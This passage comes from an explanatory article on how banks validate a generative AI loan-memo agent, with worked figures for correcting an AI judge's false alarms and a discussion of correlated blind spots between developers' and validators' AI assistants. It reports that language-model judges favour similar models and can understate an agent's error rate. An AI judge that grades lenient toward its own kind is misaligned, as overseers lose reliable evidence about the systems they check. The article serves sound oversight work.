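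The argument for human review is stronger when errors are obvious and easy to undo. An employee who asks for a draft email knows what she meant to say and can quickly see whether the draft makes sense. The OCC's criteria support this, since they consider whether a decision is reversible.

### Testing with another language model

Reviewers can't read enough memos to test the agent thoroughly by hand, so they increasingly use a second language model, which can grade thousands of memos overnight. They give this model each memo, the original documents and a list of questions, such as whether each figure in the memo appears in a document and whether the stated reason supports the recommendation. The model answers each question and cites its evidence.

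Almost a third of the banks in Risk.net's study have partly automated the testing of generative AI, but few use it to approve a system without human sign-off. That caution makes sense because the automated judge also makes mistakes, which distort the result in a way that is easy to miss.

Suppose Northmere's judge grades 2,000 memos, of which 100 contain a serious error. It catches 80 of them, and it wrongly flags 5% of the 1,900 good memos, or 95. It has flagged 175 memos and puts the error rate at 8.75%, when the truth is 5%. More than half of its alarms are false. Reviewers who know how often the judge is wrong can correct for this:

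true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 5%. To use the formula, the reviewers need a set of memos that people have graded carefully. Building this set takes the most work because errors are rare, and to find 100 bad memos they would have to grade about 2,000. They can plant errors to save time, but planted errors tend to be more obvious than real ones, which makes the judge look better than it is. They also have to repeat the exercise when the agent or the judge changes, since a judge that is good at spotting one version's mistakes may miss the next version's.

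Ordinary software can do some checks without a judge, such as comparing the income in the memo with the income in the payroll record, and it will give the same answer every time. It makes sense to use the language model only for the questions that ordinary software can't answer.

### When reviewer and developer use the same model

Validators also use AI for their own work. It can summarize 300 pages of documentation, suggest tests and write code to rebuild a model. Rebuilding Northmere's loan model from its documentation might take a validator two weeks by hand and two days with an AI assistant. For an understaffed team, this could deepen reviews more than any change in the rules.

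But Northmere's developers probably used an AI assistant too, and it may have been the same one. Suppose the documentation is unclear about how to treat blank income fields. The developers' assistant treated them as zero, and the validator's assistant does the same. The two versions of the model agree exactly, and the validator reports a successful replication.

A reviewer may be independent in every sense that supervisors describe, but her evidence is not independent if her AI assistant tends to overlook the same faults as the developers' assistant. If each side overlooks 10% of faults and their oversights are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. That share rises to 7% if the reviewer's assistant overlooks 70% of the faults that the developers' assistant overlooked.

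Choosing a different company's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models also tended to share errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. If Northmere's judge and its agent run on the same model, the agent's measured error rate may be too low.

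These experiments used standard test questions and did not involve bank validation, where a reviewer can give the assistant different instructions from the developer's. The same model may catch some of its own mistakes when someone asks it to look for faults. People also share blind spots, and two validators who learned from the same textbook may both forget to check whether an input would have been available at the time of the decision.

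A bank can measure the overlap. Northmere could hide 50 faults in an old model's code and documents, then give the files to the developers' assistant, the validators' assistant and a validator working without one. If both assistants miss the same 12 faults and the validator finds eight of those, the bank learns how much her unaided review adds and which kinds of fault it should focus on. Until the bank has such figures, it would be prudent for reviewers to record which AI they and the developers used, and to base at least one important test in every tier 1 review on evidence that no language model produced, such as 50 memos that a person has traced back to the original payslips.
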